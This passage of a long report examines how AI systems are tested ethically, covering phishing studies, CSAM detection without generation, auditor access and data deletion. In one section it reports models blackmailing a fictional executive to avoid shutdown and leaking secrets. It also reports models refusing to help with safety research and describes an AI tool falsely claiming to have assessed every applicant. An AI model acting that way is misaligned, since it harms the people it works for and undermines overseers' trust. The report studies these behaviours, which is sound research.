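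Similarly, in phishing tests, prior consent is a bigger problem for estimating how many people a scam would catch than for comparing two models, which is usually what a developer needs. Suppose a warning makes everyone a third less likely to click, so that rates of 54% and 12% fall to 36% and 8%. People are still four and a half times as likely to click on the better email, but the test understates how many it would fool. A cover story can also raise the rates, because people who have signed up for marketing emails may click on one out of politeness.

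### Other ways to run the test

The most common compromise is to get general consent first and give a full explanation afterwards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which some persuaders steered people towards wrong answers. The researchers later told participants who the persuader had been and gave them the correct answers where these were known.

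If a test gives participants a false belief, researchers need to correct it as well as explain the test. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone whom the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. Researchers running longer studies also need a way to reach people who drop out, because they may otherwise keep the false belief.

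Researchers can give participants more control by asking them to consent to a range of possible tricks. The consent form might list disguised senders, false claims and hidden attempts to persuade, with a note that some, all or none of these will happen. Participants can cross out anything they would find upsetting. They know more than they would if given a cover story, but they cannot tell which message is the test. This approach also fits the US exemption for harmless deception.

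Researchers can study some questions without deceiving anyone. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 US workers rate emails that they knew were simulated phishing. Participants supplied their name, workplace, job, a coworker's first name and a shared project, and GPT-4o wrote messages that used progressively more of this information. The odds that someone would choose "open the link" rose by 28% with each of the three increases, roughly doubling from the least personal emails to the most. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Francia and colleagues chose this design because a field test with coworkers' names would have sent highly personal deceptive emails into real workplaces.

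Researchers can also replace the human target with a model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one developed alongside an experiment on people.

| Design | What participants know beforehand | Cost to validity |
|---|---|---|
| General consent, explanation afterwards | That they are in a study | The cover story can raise or lower the success rate |
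| Consent to a range of tricks | What kinds of deception may occur | More alert participants probably make the system look less persuasive |
| Open rating of messages | Everything | Shows what people say they would do, not what they do |
| Simulated targets | Nobody takes part | May reflect the simulation and not how people behave |

Simulated targets are best for discarding weak or dangerous designs before anyone recruits participants, not for estimating how many people a system would fool.

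### Whether a system misleads the people it works for

Testing an AI system's honesty towards its own users can be simple. The maker of the CV-screening tool could give it 10,000 invented applications, 400 of them in files that will not open, and ask for a summary. If the system reports that it assessed everyone, but its log shows that it did not read those 400, the maker has found a false report without using any real applicant's data. It is harder to test what a system does when it has a reason to act against its employer.

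In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of such tests on 16 models from several developers. In one, a model manages email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Another test gave models a chance to leak confidential designs to a competitor.

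The researchers invented the company and everyone in it. With a real inbox, they would have had to read about somebody's affair, and a threat that reached the executive could have done serious harm. Invented emails also let them change one fact at a time. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the models did not misbehave.

To check whether the setting was believable, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is some evidence that the model was not just playing along with a test. However, the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, and whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made blackmail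 more likely. As with invented CVs, a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

Anthropic acknowledged that the emails put the important facts unusually close together and left the model few other options. It knew of no similar blackmail in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming in general. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, and argued that researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily described behaviour in terms of human motives. The blackmail tests show that models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work, or whether a model had a lasting aim or was simply continuing a story that pointed towards blackmail.

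More recent tests use more ordinary material, such as software projects. In its 2026 alignment case study, the AI Security Institute simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company and checked whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to help with the research. A software project is also less intrusive to imitate than an inbox, because it contains fewer facts about people's private lives.

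Testers can also replay real conversations, as OpenAI does with production chats. Velez and colleagues replayed opening messages from people who had joined their study to see how often a chatbot with secret instructions would slip in an argument about a policy. They wanted instructions that would make the chatbot do this in 25% to 55% of conversations. In live use, it raised the policy in only about 3.4%. Even realistic records can therefore give a poor estimate of how often a behavior will occur, because the estimate also depends on which conversations the tester replays.

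### A protocol for a phishing test

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model's personalised emails fool more people than generic ones. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the claim and the sample size. If the laboratory expects click rates like those that Czybik and colleagues found for generic and AI-personalised emails, it needs about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ethics board should approve the plan and any later change to it.
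2. Recruit adults individually, not through their manager. The consent form should explain that over the next two months they may receive messages that misrepresent who sent them and why, and that the laboratory will search public web pages about them and record their responses. People should be able to rule out topics and to leave without losing their payment.
3. Build small profiles. A job title and a professional interest may be enough. The laboratory should leave out health, religion, family and colleagues' names, and run the model on its own computers. Someone should check that each profile describes the right person, since Heiding and colleagues found that 4% of theirs did not.
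4. Have a person read every email before it goes out. The emails should not contain threats or invented family emergencies, or impersonate a real person or organisation that has not agreed to it.
5. Wait a few weeks after recruitment, then assign people to groups at random and send the emails over a short period, before participants can warn one another. The link should record only a code and the time. It must never ask for a password or payment, or download anything.
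6. Explain the test at once to anyone who clicks, and to everyone else within a day of the last email. Participants should be able to see their own profile, ask questions and withdraw their data. The laboratory should never tell an employer who clicked.
7. Destroy the profiles on a date set beforehand, such as 30 days after the debriefing. This includes the search results, the personalised emails, the list that links codes to names, and any backups. A second person should confirm the deletion, and the laboratory should keep only the totals for each group.
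8. Restrict the tool as well as the data. The software for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* is available only to official security institutions and academic researchers, after an ethical review and under a confidentiality agreement.

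## Testing for sexual images of children and intimate images of adults

A company that makes an image generator needs to know whether it will produce sexual images of children, but asking it for one could create child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Unlike adults who agree to receive deceptive emails for a study, children cannot consent to appear in such images, and no parent can consent for them. Most work in this field therefore assesses what a generator can produce without generating the images.

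### How an AI image can harm a real child

An AI-generated image can show a real child. Offenders alter ordinary photographs and use the results for blackmail, and they train models on pictures of past abuse to make new images of the same victims. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 1 in 17 US 13- to 17-year-olds said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. Images of children who do not exist also do harm, because police have to search through them for children who need rescuing.

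If a laboratory deletes a test image as soon as it is made, nobody can use it for blackmail and it does not slow the police down, but it may still show a real child. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, regard making a new image as in itself a further abuse of the victim. This objection is strongest when the model under test comes from an offender who trained it on a particular child. It is weaker for a general-purpose generator, although the tester cannot rule out that a face in the output comes from the training data. Seeing the images may also traumatize whoever checks them.

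### What the law allows

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds, so a tester may break the law even if the generator refuses. But as Mai and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. A tester can hardly rely on this, because whether an image is obscene depends partly on local community standards, and nobody knows before the test what the generator will produce.

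England and Wales ban both photorealistic AI images of child abuse and non-realistic ones, such as cartoons. For intimate images of adults, the law in both countries depends on consent, so an image the person agreed to is generally lawful. The table summarises the comparison that Mai and colleagues published in November 2026.

| | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
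| Making CSAM with AI | Illegal | Illegal, with the limits set by the Supreme Court | Illegal in most |
| Making an intimate image of an adult without consent | Illegal | Not covered | Illegal in some |
| Sharing such an image | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Making tools designed for CSAM | New offence | Not covered | Illegal in some |
| Testing exemption | Enacted but not yet operational | None | None |

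A tester can also face legal risk for possessing a model. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for creating CSAM, which could apply to a researcher who collects offenders' models to study them. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have NIST write voluntary practices for finding CSAM in training data, but it would not authorize tests that generate images.

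Organisations that work with CSAM every day cannot easily run the test for a company. According to Kale and colleagues, US reporting hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM and use it to train detection software, but not to generate it. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to hold and generate it, but they can lack the money or expertise to assess AI models. AI companies have the expertise but, apart from narrow exceptions, are not allowed to hold or generate CSAM.

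#### Section 111 in the UK

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers address this by making regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create illegal sexual images. It covers CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025), the Home Office said the power was needed because companies could not test their models without serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

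Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each tester. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, the British reporting hotline, as possible testers. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group to help prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

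The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but in November Mai and colleagues reported that the defence was still not operational. Until ministers make the regulations and authorise somebody, section 111 protects no one. Even then, it will protect testers only against the UK offences it lists, so a British tester who uses servers in the United States could still break US law. It permits tests but does not require developers to run them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

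The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not taken effect by August 2026. When it does, researchers who hold such tools will need an authorisation under section 111 or another defence, such as proof that they were working to prevent crime.

### Testing the parts separately

A developer can lawfully test whether its model can depict children and, separately, whether it can depict adult nudity. Both results matter because image generators can combine concepts that did not appear together in their training data. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses, and the models then generated pictures of blonde people wearing glasses.

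This ability appeared rather suddenly as the researchers added training pictures. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the output showed the combination, and with 1,000 it was 1.5%. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards the combination, and it succeeded 27% of the time with 250 pictures. A test of a model's default behaviour can therefore greatly underestimate what a determined offender could get from it.

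If a model can depict both children and adult nudity, its developer should assume that it may combine them. This justifies adding safeguards, but it does not prove that the finished product would make CSAM, because filters on requests and outputs may stop it. If the model cannot depict one of the two, misuse is harder, though not impossible. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a freely downloadable image generator, left out training pictures that software had rated as highly sexual. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers later obtained explicit images from it anyway. An offender can also add a missing ability to a downloadable model through further training.

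A test for intimate images of adults may produce images of someone who looks younger than 18, so the tester should restrict it to people who are plainly much older and have software screen the results before anyone opens them.

### A harmless stand-in

Testing the parts separately does not show how easily a model combines them. To test that, a tester can replace the illegal combination with a harmless one. Creţu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses" to find out whether a developer can prevent CSAM by removing pictures of children from the training data. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

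They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures that show children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that don't. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of which show children, it would miss more than eight million pictures of children.

They then trained image models from scratch on two collections, with and without filtering, and paid people to judge whether the output showed a child wearing glasses. To measure difficulty, they calculated how many attempts somebody would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

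1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For example, if 23% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.77¹² ≈ 96%. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which would hardly delay an offender. The one clear effect of filtering was that the children in the images looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without filtering. Further training of the filtered models removed most of the protection and reduced the age difference to about three years.

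Better filtering of training data would not stop a model from learning the filtered content through further training. The researchers tested this with a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model's release. The model's training data therefore contained no images of the character, as if a perfect filter had removed them. The model could not draw the character at first, but after further training it drew the character wearing glasses in as many as 87 of 100 images.

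The results are good evidence that filtering alone is a weak defence, especially for models that anyone can download. They are much weaker evidence of how many attempts it would take to make CSAM. Pictures of children in glasses show faces and clothed bodies, whereas abuse images may show neither, and the researchers could not lawfully check whether the two are equally hard to generate. The researchers also used small models, and they expect filtering to work less well in larger ones because more pictures of children would get past the filter. If a model failed to draw a child in glasses, its developer could not conclude that it was safe.

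The researchers also used public photographs of three child actors to test whether filtering prevents offenders from adapting a model to a particular child, and found that it did not. They kept the children's names and images out of the paper, had only team members judge the results, and promised to delete the adapted models. They had assumed that publicly posted photographs were fair to use, but later wrote that they should ideally have asked the children and their parents. Testing with a harmless substitute for an abusive image still requires consent from the person pictured.

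### Inspecting a model without making images

Websites that host other people's models receive too many uploads to test them all by generating images, even if the law allowed it. Many of the uploads are LoRAs, small add-on files that change what an image generator draws, and offenders train some of these on abuse images. CivitAI, one such website, has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month.

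Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from two universities and the child-protection charity Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing that never produces a picture. The image generators they studied start from random noise and clean it up in steps until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing runs these steps with the add-on attached and without a text prompt. It records the activity inside the model and does not convert the result into an image. In its simplest form, the method averages the activity over all steps and all samples of noise:

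fingerprint(Δ) = (1/m) × Σⱼ [ (1/T) × Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ) ]

Here Δ is the add-on, νⱼ is one of m samples of random noise, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ is the activity at step t. For example, if one internal measurement is 2 and 4 over two steps for the first sample, and 3 and 7 for the second, the sample averages are 3 and 5. The entry in the fingerprint is the average of those, 4. A real fingerprint contains many such entries. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which fingerprints belong to harmful add-ons.

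#### Comparison with the raw weights

The researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They compared Gaussian probing with a simpler method, in which the classifier works from a compressed copy of the add-on's numerical weights. Both methods distinguished the two classes well. On picture collections that the classifier had not seen, the simpler method did better for two of the three image generators.

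However, for those same two generators, the raw-weight classifier could also tell one harmless collection from another, so it was probably relying on quirks of the collections, which would make it easier to fool. On about 1,000 add-ons from CivitAI, both methods scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers disguised the files without changing how the files worked, the score for raw weights fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94.

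These 2,000 add-ons involved no child abuse, but the pornography came from public collections, which may include intimate images shared without consent. Thorn's software removed suspected CSAM, but the researchers acknowledged that other abusive pictures could remain. They promised to delete the adult collections and the add-ons trained on them when they published the paper.

#### Results on real abuse models

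For the final test, authorised bodies gave access to add-ons that offenders had made for creating CSAM. The researchers never possessed these files or saw any abuse images. Gaussian probing identified every add-on. The last column shows how high the true miss rate could be, at 95% confidence, if the add-ons are a random sample.

| Image generator | Abuse add-ons tested | Identified | Possible miss rate |
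|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Up to 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | Up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | Up to 4% |

Raw weights did much worse on these small samples. Gaussian probing also flagged up to about 4% of other add-ons as abuse models. These were counted as errors, but some of the pornographic add-ons may really have been abuse models, because their makers could have included abuse images in the training data.

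Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a large website. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are abuse models and the method wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag about 2,100 files, and only about one in 21 of those will be an abuse model. Staff cannot check doubtful files by using them to generate images. The method therefore helps staff decide which files to hold back and examine, but a flag does not prove that somebody has committed a crime.

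Gaussian probing detects whether someone trained an add-on directly on a certain kind of material. It has not been shown to work on complete models, so a developer cannot use it to certify a new general-purpose generator. It also has not been shown to work on two innocent-looking add-ons that produce CSAM when an offender combines them.

Legal risk also remains, because somebody has to hold the suspect file. Guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model's weights could fall under that rule.

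### Matching known images in training data

Another approach searches the model's training data for known abuse images instead of testing the model itself. Software turns each picture into a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of pictures that hotlines have confirmed as CSAM. Some kinds of hash barely change if somebody resizes or slightly edits the picture. Companies can get lists of hashes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US reporting hotline, but the public cannot.

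The best-known example is the 2023 audit of LAION-5B by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures, and developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel selected links that the dataset's labels marked as probably unsafe and sent them to a matching service, so he did not have to look at the pictures. He then searched for similar entries, and a Canadian child-protection centre helped verify the results. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

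Hash matching finds only pictures that a hotline has already identified. According to Creţu and colleagues, LAION had used hashes and keywords to remove CSAM before it first released the dataset, yet Thiel still found matches. His total was probably too low, partly because many links no longer worked and he examined only part of the list. Each match is still serious for the children concerned, because every copy of the dataset's pictures spreads the record of their abuse.

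The audit could not show what a model trained on LAION-5B can generate. A few thousand images among billions may have little effect on the model, and a model trained on data free of abuse images may still combine children with adult nudity. Websites also use hashes to block known abuse models, but Kale and colleagues point out that ordinary file hashes no longer match after a minor change to the file.

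### What companies and charities do

Thorn has become a link between AI researchers and organisations that may lawfully handle abuse material. Its staff helped write both the paper on Gaussian probing and the survey of open problems by Kale and colleagues. Researchers develop a method on lawful pictures, then an authorised body applies it to the real material and returns the results. This keeps CSAM out of universities and companies, but makes the results hard to check. Suriyakumar and colleagues had good reasons to withhold where the abuse models came from and how they were verified, but an independent team cannot repeat the test without those details. Thorn also supplies detection software to companies. A second authorised body should therefore confirm the results before websites depend on them.

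In 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI, which OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies pledged to follow. The accompanying recommendations include keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, added guidance and a reporting template in 2026.

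Readers can learn little from a pledge about what a company has tested. Kale and colleagues write that some developers report using stand-ins and others avoid testing for CSAM altogether. They also read the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no model or system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Of the other nine, only OpenAI's two Sora video models had cards that discussed CSAM. The other companies may run tests without publishing them, since details of safeguards can help offenders. But a company could, without revealing how to defeat its safeguards, state whether it tested the parts separately, used a stand-in or inspected the model, and whether anyone outside the company checked the result.

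### Whether the United States should exempt testers

The case for a US exemption is that no lawful substitute shows whether the finished product will make CSAM when an offender tries to obtain it, which is the most important question. Without a direct test, a developer may not learn that its safeguards have failed until a hotline receives the images. Kale and colleagues call for a secure way for vetted institutions to test for this ability. Direct tests would also make the substitutes more useful. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised bodies could repeat substitute tests on real material to find out when the results also apply there. If a few such studies showed that one substitute was reliable, most developers would never need to generate an illegal image.

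The main fear is that offenders would exploit an exemption. Someone caught with AI-generated abuse images could claim to have been testing a model. A dishonest employee could use a real testing programme as cover, and a leak would put new abuse images into circulation. Kale and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of misuse, leaks and exposure, and say any scheme would need carefully limited rules.

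Prior authorisation addresses the first of these fears fairly well. If the law protects only named organisations that applied beforehand, an offender cannot use a made-up research project as a defence after an arrest. A general defence for anyone acting in good faith would be much easier to abuse. The UK chose prior authorisation, with conditions and possible fines, and this seems the better model for Congress.

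An exemption should also limit how many images a tester may make. A developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that its safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were 1%, completing all 3,000 would create about 30 illegal images. But the first failure shows that the safeguards need repair, so the authorisation could require the tester to stop there. Other sensible conditions would be an isolated computer, software that scores the output so that people rarely have to see it, two authorised staff at every session, and psychological support for them.

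The exemption should not cover models that offenders have trained on a particular victim. Any image from such a model would abuse that child again, and investigators can learn a good deal by inspecting the model file without generating images. Congress would also have to reconcile the exemption with existing reporting duties. US platforms must report CSAM when they become aware of it, but a company should not have to flood the hotline with reports of its own test images.

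A company that passes an authorised test might then treat its product as safe, even though offenders work together and keep finding new weaknesses. The result should therefore apply only to the version tested and lapse when the company changes the product.

### Intimate images of adults

Tests with adults can come much closer to real misuse, because an adult can agree to be the subject. A system cannot detect from a clothed photograph whether the person in it has consented, so a volunteer's picture is a realistic substitute for a victim's in a way that a picture of a child wearing glasses is not.

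In early 2026, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by giving it clothed pictures of themselves and one another. Users had been making Grok undress women in photographs on the social network X, and X had announced new restrictions before the test. In many cases the reporters told Grok that the person in the picture had not agreed or would be humiliated. Reuters reported that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later the same month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

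The test is strong evidence that the restrictions did not work reliably, since even a few failures would have shown that. Its results are a poor guide to how often Grok complied with ordinary users, because only nine reporters took part and they chose what to ask. The fall from 82% to 67% between the rounds could be chance.

Testers can also compare services across a whole market. Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, who tested whether 155 face-swap services would put a face into a nude picture. About 70% did. Both the person whose face the tester uploads and the person whose body appears in the nude picture should consent to this kind of test.

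Testing with volunteers who are not famous does not measure how well a service protects celebrities, because the service may block celebrities' faces and accept everyone else's. Such tests do represent a large group of victims. In a study of the forum 4chan that Mai and colleagues cite, people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets of AI "nudification", compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

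Before consenting to such a test, a volunteer needs to know which services will receive the photograph, what kinds of image may come back, who will see them, and that the service may keep copies the tester cannot delete. To avoid pressure from managers, it is better to recruit volunteers from outside the team and let them run the test on their own pictures in private, reporting only whether the service complied. Volunteers should also look clearly older than 18, since an altered picture of a young-looking adult could count as an illegal image of a child.

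## Giving outsiders access, publishing results and deleting data

When a company tests its own AI system, outsiders can check the results only if they have access to the data behind them, but anyone with access could leak or misuse that data. The company also has to decide how much detail to publish and when to delete the data.

### Four kinds of access

An outside auditor of the CV-screening tool could work in any of these ways:

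| Access | What the auditor can check | What the company can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the coded records | Every calculation, as often as necessary | Applications it left out of the copy |
| Work inside the company's systems | The calculations, the raw files and how staff prepared them | Files and earlier tests that it does not mention |
| Questions to a sealed environment that returns only totals | Any total that the environment allows | Mistakes in individual records |
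| Data from volunteers | How the system treated those people | Its internal records, and how it treated everyone else |

Giving the auditor a copy of the data allows the most freedom but puts applicants at the most risk, and Article 4a of the AI Act may forbid it. Whenever the data come from the company, the auditor also needs to check that none are missing. For example, the auditor could ask the employer for 100 randomly chosen rejection emails and look for those applicants in the maker's file. If the maker had left out 3% of rejected applicants, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 was missing. This check depends on the employer keeping its own records, separate from the maker's.

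Companies often refuse access on the grounds of trade secrecy or users' privacy. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less access. In some US discrimination cases, a rejected applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory tool would have worked about as well. Proving this directly could mean training an alternative to the company's model. The method instead trains as few as seven small models on a small sample of the company's training data, then uses a formula to estimate how fair a full-sized model could be without losing accuracy. The company would also have to disclose the approximate size of its model and training dataset. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data, and a company could still distort the result by supplying an unrepresentative sample.

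### An inspection room at OpenAI

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search its training data for their articles. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tool for this. It instead offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers' experts could run their own searches.

In a motion asking the judge to punish OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. Its engineers then erased all the programs and search results on one of the machines. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had been able to search its data all along, and that they learned this only when they questioned its witness a second time, in April 2026.

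These are the publishers' allegations, and OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Whichever side is right, any auditor in a sealed environment depends on the company for software, computers and time. The access agreement should therefore list the tools the auditor may install, give the auditor a place to save results that the company cannot erase, and require the company to disclose its own earlier tests.

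Forcing a company to give access is also expensive. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. Few rejected job applicants could afford even a small fraction of that.

### Data from volunteers

An auditor can avoid depending on the company by asking its users for data. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons stop unwanted recommendations. 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension and shared data on more than 567 million recommended videos. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Clicking it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and no feedback for the control group.

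"Don't recommend channel" worked best, preventing 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Dislike" prevented 12%. YouTube objected that its buttons are not meant to block whole topics, and the percentages do depend on which videos Mozilla counted as similar to a rejected one. The volunteers may also have been unusually annoyed by their recommendations. But random assignment kept the comparison between buttons fair, and YouTube had no control over which data Mozilla received.

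Applicants in the EU and UK could do something similar with the CV-screening tool by asking the employer for a copy of their own data and passing it to an auditor. Rejected applicants would probably be keener to take part, so the auditor could use the donated records to find particular faults but not to estimate the tool's overall rejection rate.

### Breaking the terms of service

Outside testers may break a company's terms of service even if their work is legal. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had been collecting political advertisements with a browser extension. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited many ordinary safety tests, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. They knew of public-interest researchers who had lost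 accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

A company could also sue a tester under US laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. This threat may deter testing even if companies rarely sue. In the *Times* case, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is that a company would not sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. The company alone would not decide what counts as good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is that the company would try not to suspend testers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve testers, so that companies could not favour testers who are friendly to them.

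The promises would not protect anyone from prosecution, so tests for illegal images would still need a legal exemption. The proposal also requires testers to stop, report the fault and delete all copies if they find other people's data. This protects those people, but a tester who stops at the first leaked phone number cannot measure how often the system leaks them. To measure that, testers would have to use planted secrets or get the company to agree to a longer test.

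OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. Companies have since put more effort into paying people who find particular faults. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who found a method that reliably defeats its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 reward scheme for biological risks required testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what the public can learn. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such schemes, published a standard promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and companies can choose to adopt it. US copyright officials declined in October 2024 to create an exemption for this kind of research, so testers still depend largely on what each company promises.

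### What small tables reveal

Suppose the employer reports that the tool accepted 7 of 12 disabled applicants at one branch. One more person applies, and the next table shows 8 of 13. A manager who knows who applied that week can work out that the new applicant is disabled and that the tool accepted her. A figure of 7 of 13 would have revealed that the tool rejected her.

The usual remedy is to publish nothing about groups below a minimum size, such as 50 people. This does not help if the employer keeps updating its totals, because a change from 200 of 1,000 to 201 of 1,001 shows that the person just added is one of the 201. Publishing one table for each hiring round instead of a running total is safer.

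Readers can also work out a missing number. If the employer hides one branch's figure but publishes 104 and 90 for the other two and a total of 200, the hidden figure must be 6. To prevent this, the employer has to hide a second figure or combine the branches.

Rounding to the nearest ten turns both 7 of 12 and 8 of 13 into 10 of 10. That hides the new applicant's result, but makes it look as if the tool accepted everyone. Rounding can also fail to hide a change when a count crosses a rounding boundary, since a rise from 14 to 15 changes the published figure from 10 to 20. Adding random noise under differential privacy also protects people against comparisons between tables. Whichever remedy the employer chooses, someone should compare each new table with all earlier ones before it is published.

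### Deleting data without losing the evidence

Once the maker deletes the individual answers, as Article 4a will eventually require, nobody can fully check its audit. Critics can still recalculate the gap and its margin of error from the published totals, but they cannot find out whether the auditor matched some answers to the wrong decisions or dropped inconvenient records.

The best solution is for a second team to repeat the analysis from the raw records before the deletion date and publish whether it got the same result. If the first team publishes a hash of its file, the second can confirm that it received the same file. The maker can then keep the analysis code, the original plan, the number of records it excluded and its invented CVs, none of which needs to contain personal data.

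Deleting everything can also hurt a rejected applicant who later wants to challenge the decision, so applicants should be able to download their own records first. US federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for at least a year, and longer if somebody files a discrimination charge. The audit answers can usually be deleted sooner than the applications, which is another reason to store them separately.

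### When a court overrides a promise to delete

OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of a user's request. On 13 May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the publishers' case ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025), the order covered temporary chats and data that users had asked OpenAI to erase, even though those users were not part of the lawsuit.

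OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September 2025.

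The publishers separately obtained a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that this would invade users' privacy, but the judge found the logs relevant and the safeguards sufficient, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. A more senior judge upheld her decision in January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports. In March the first judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

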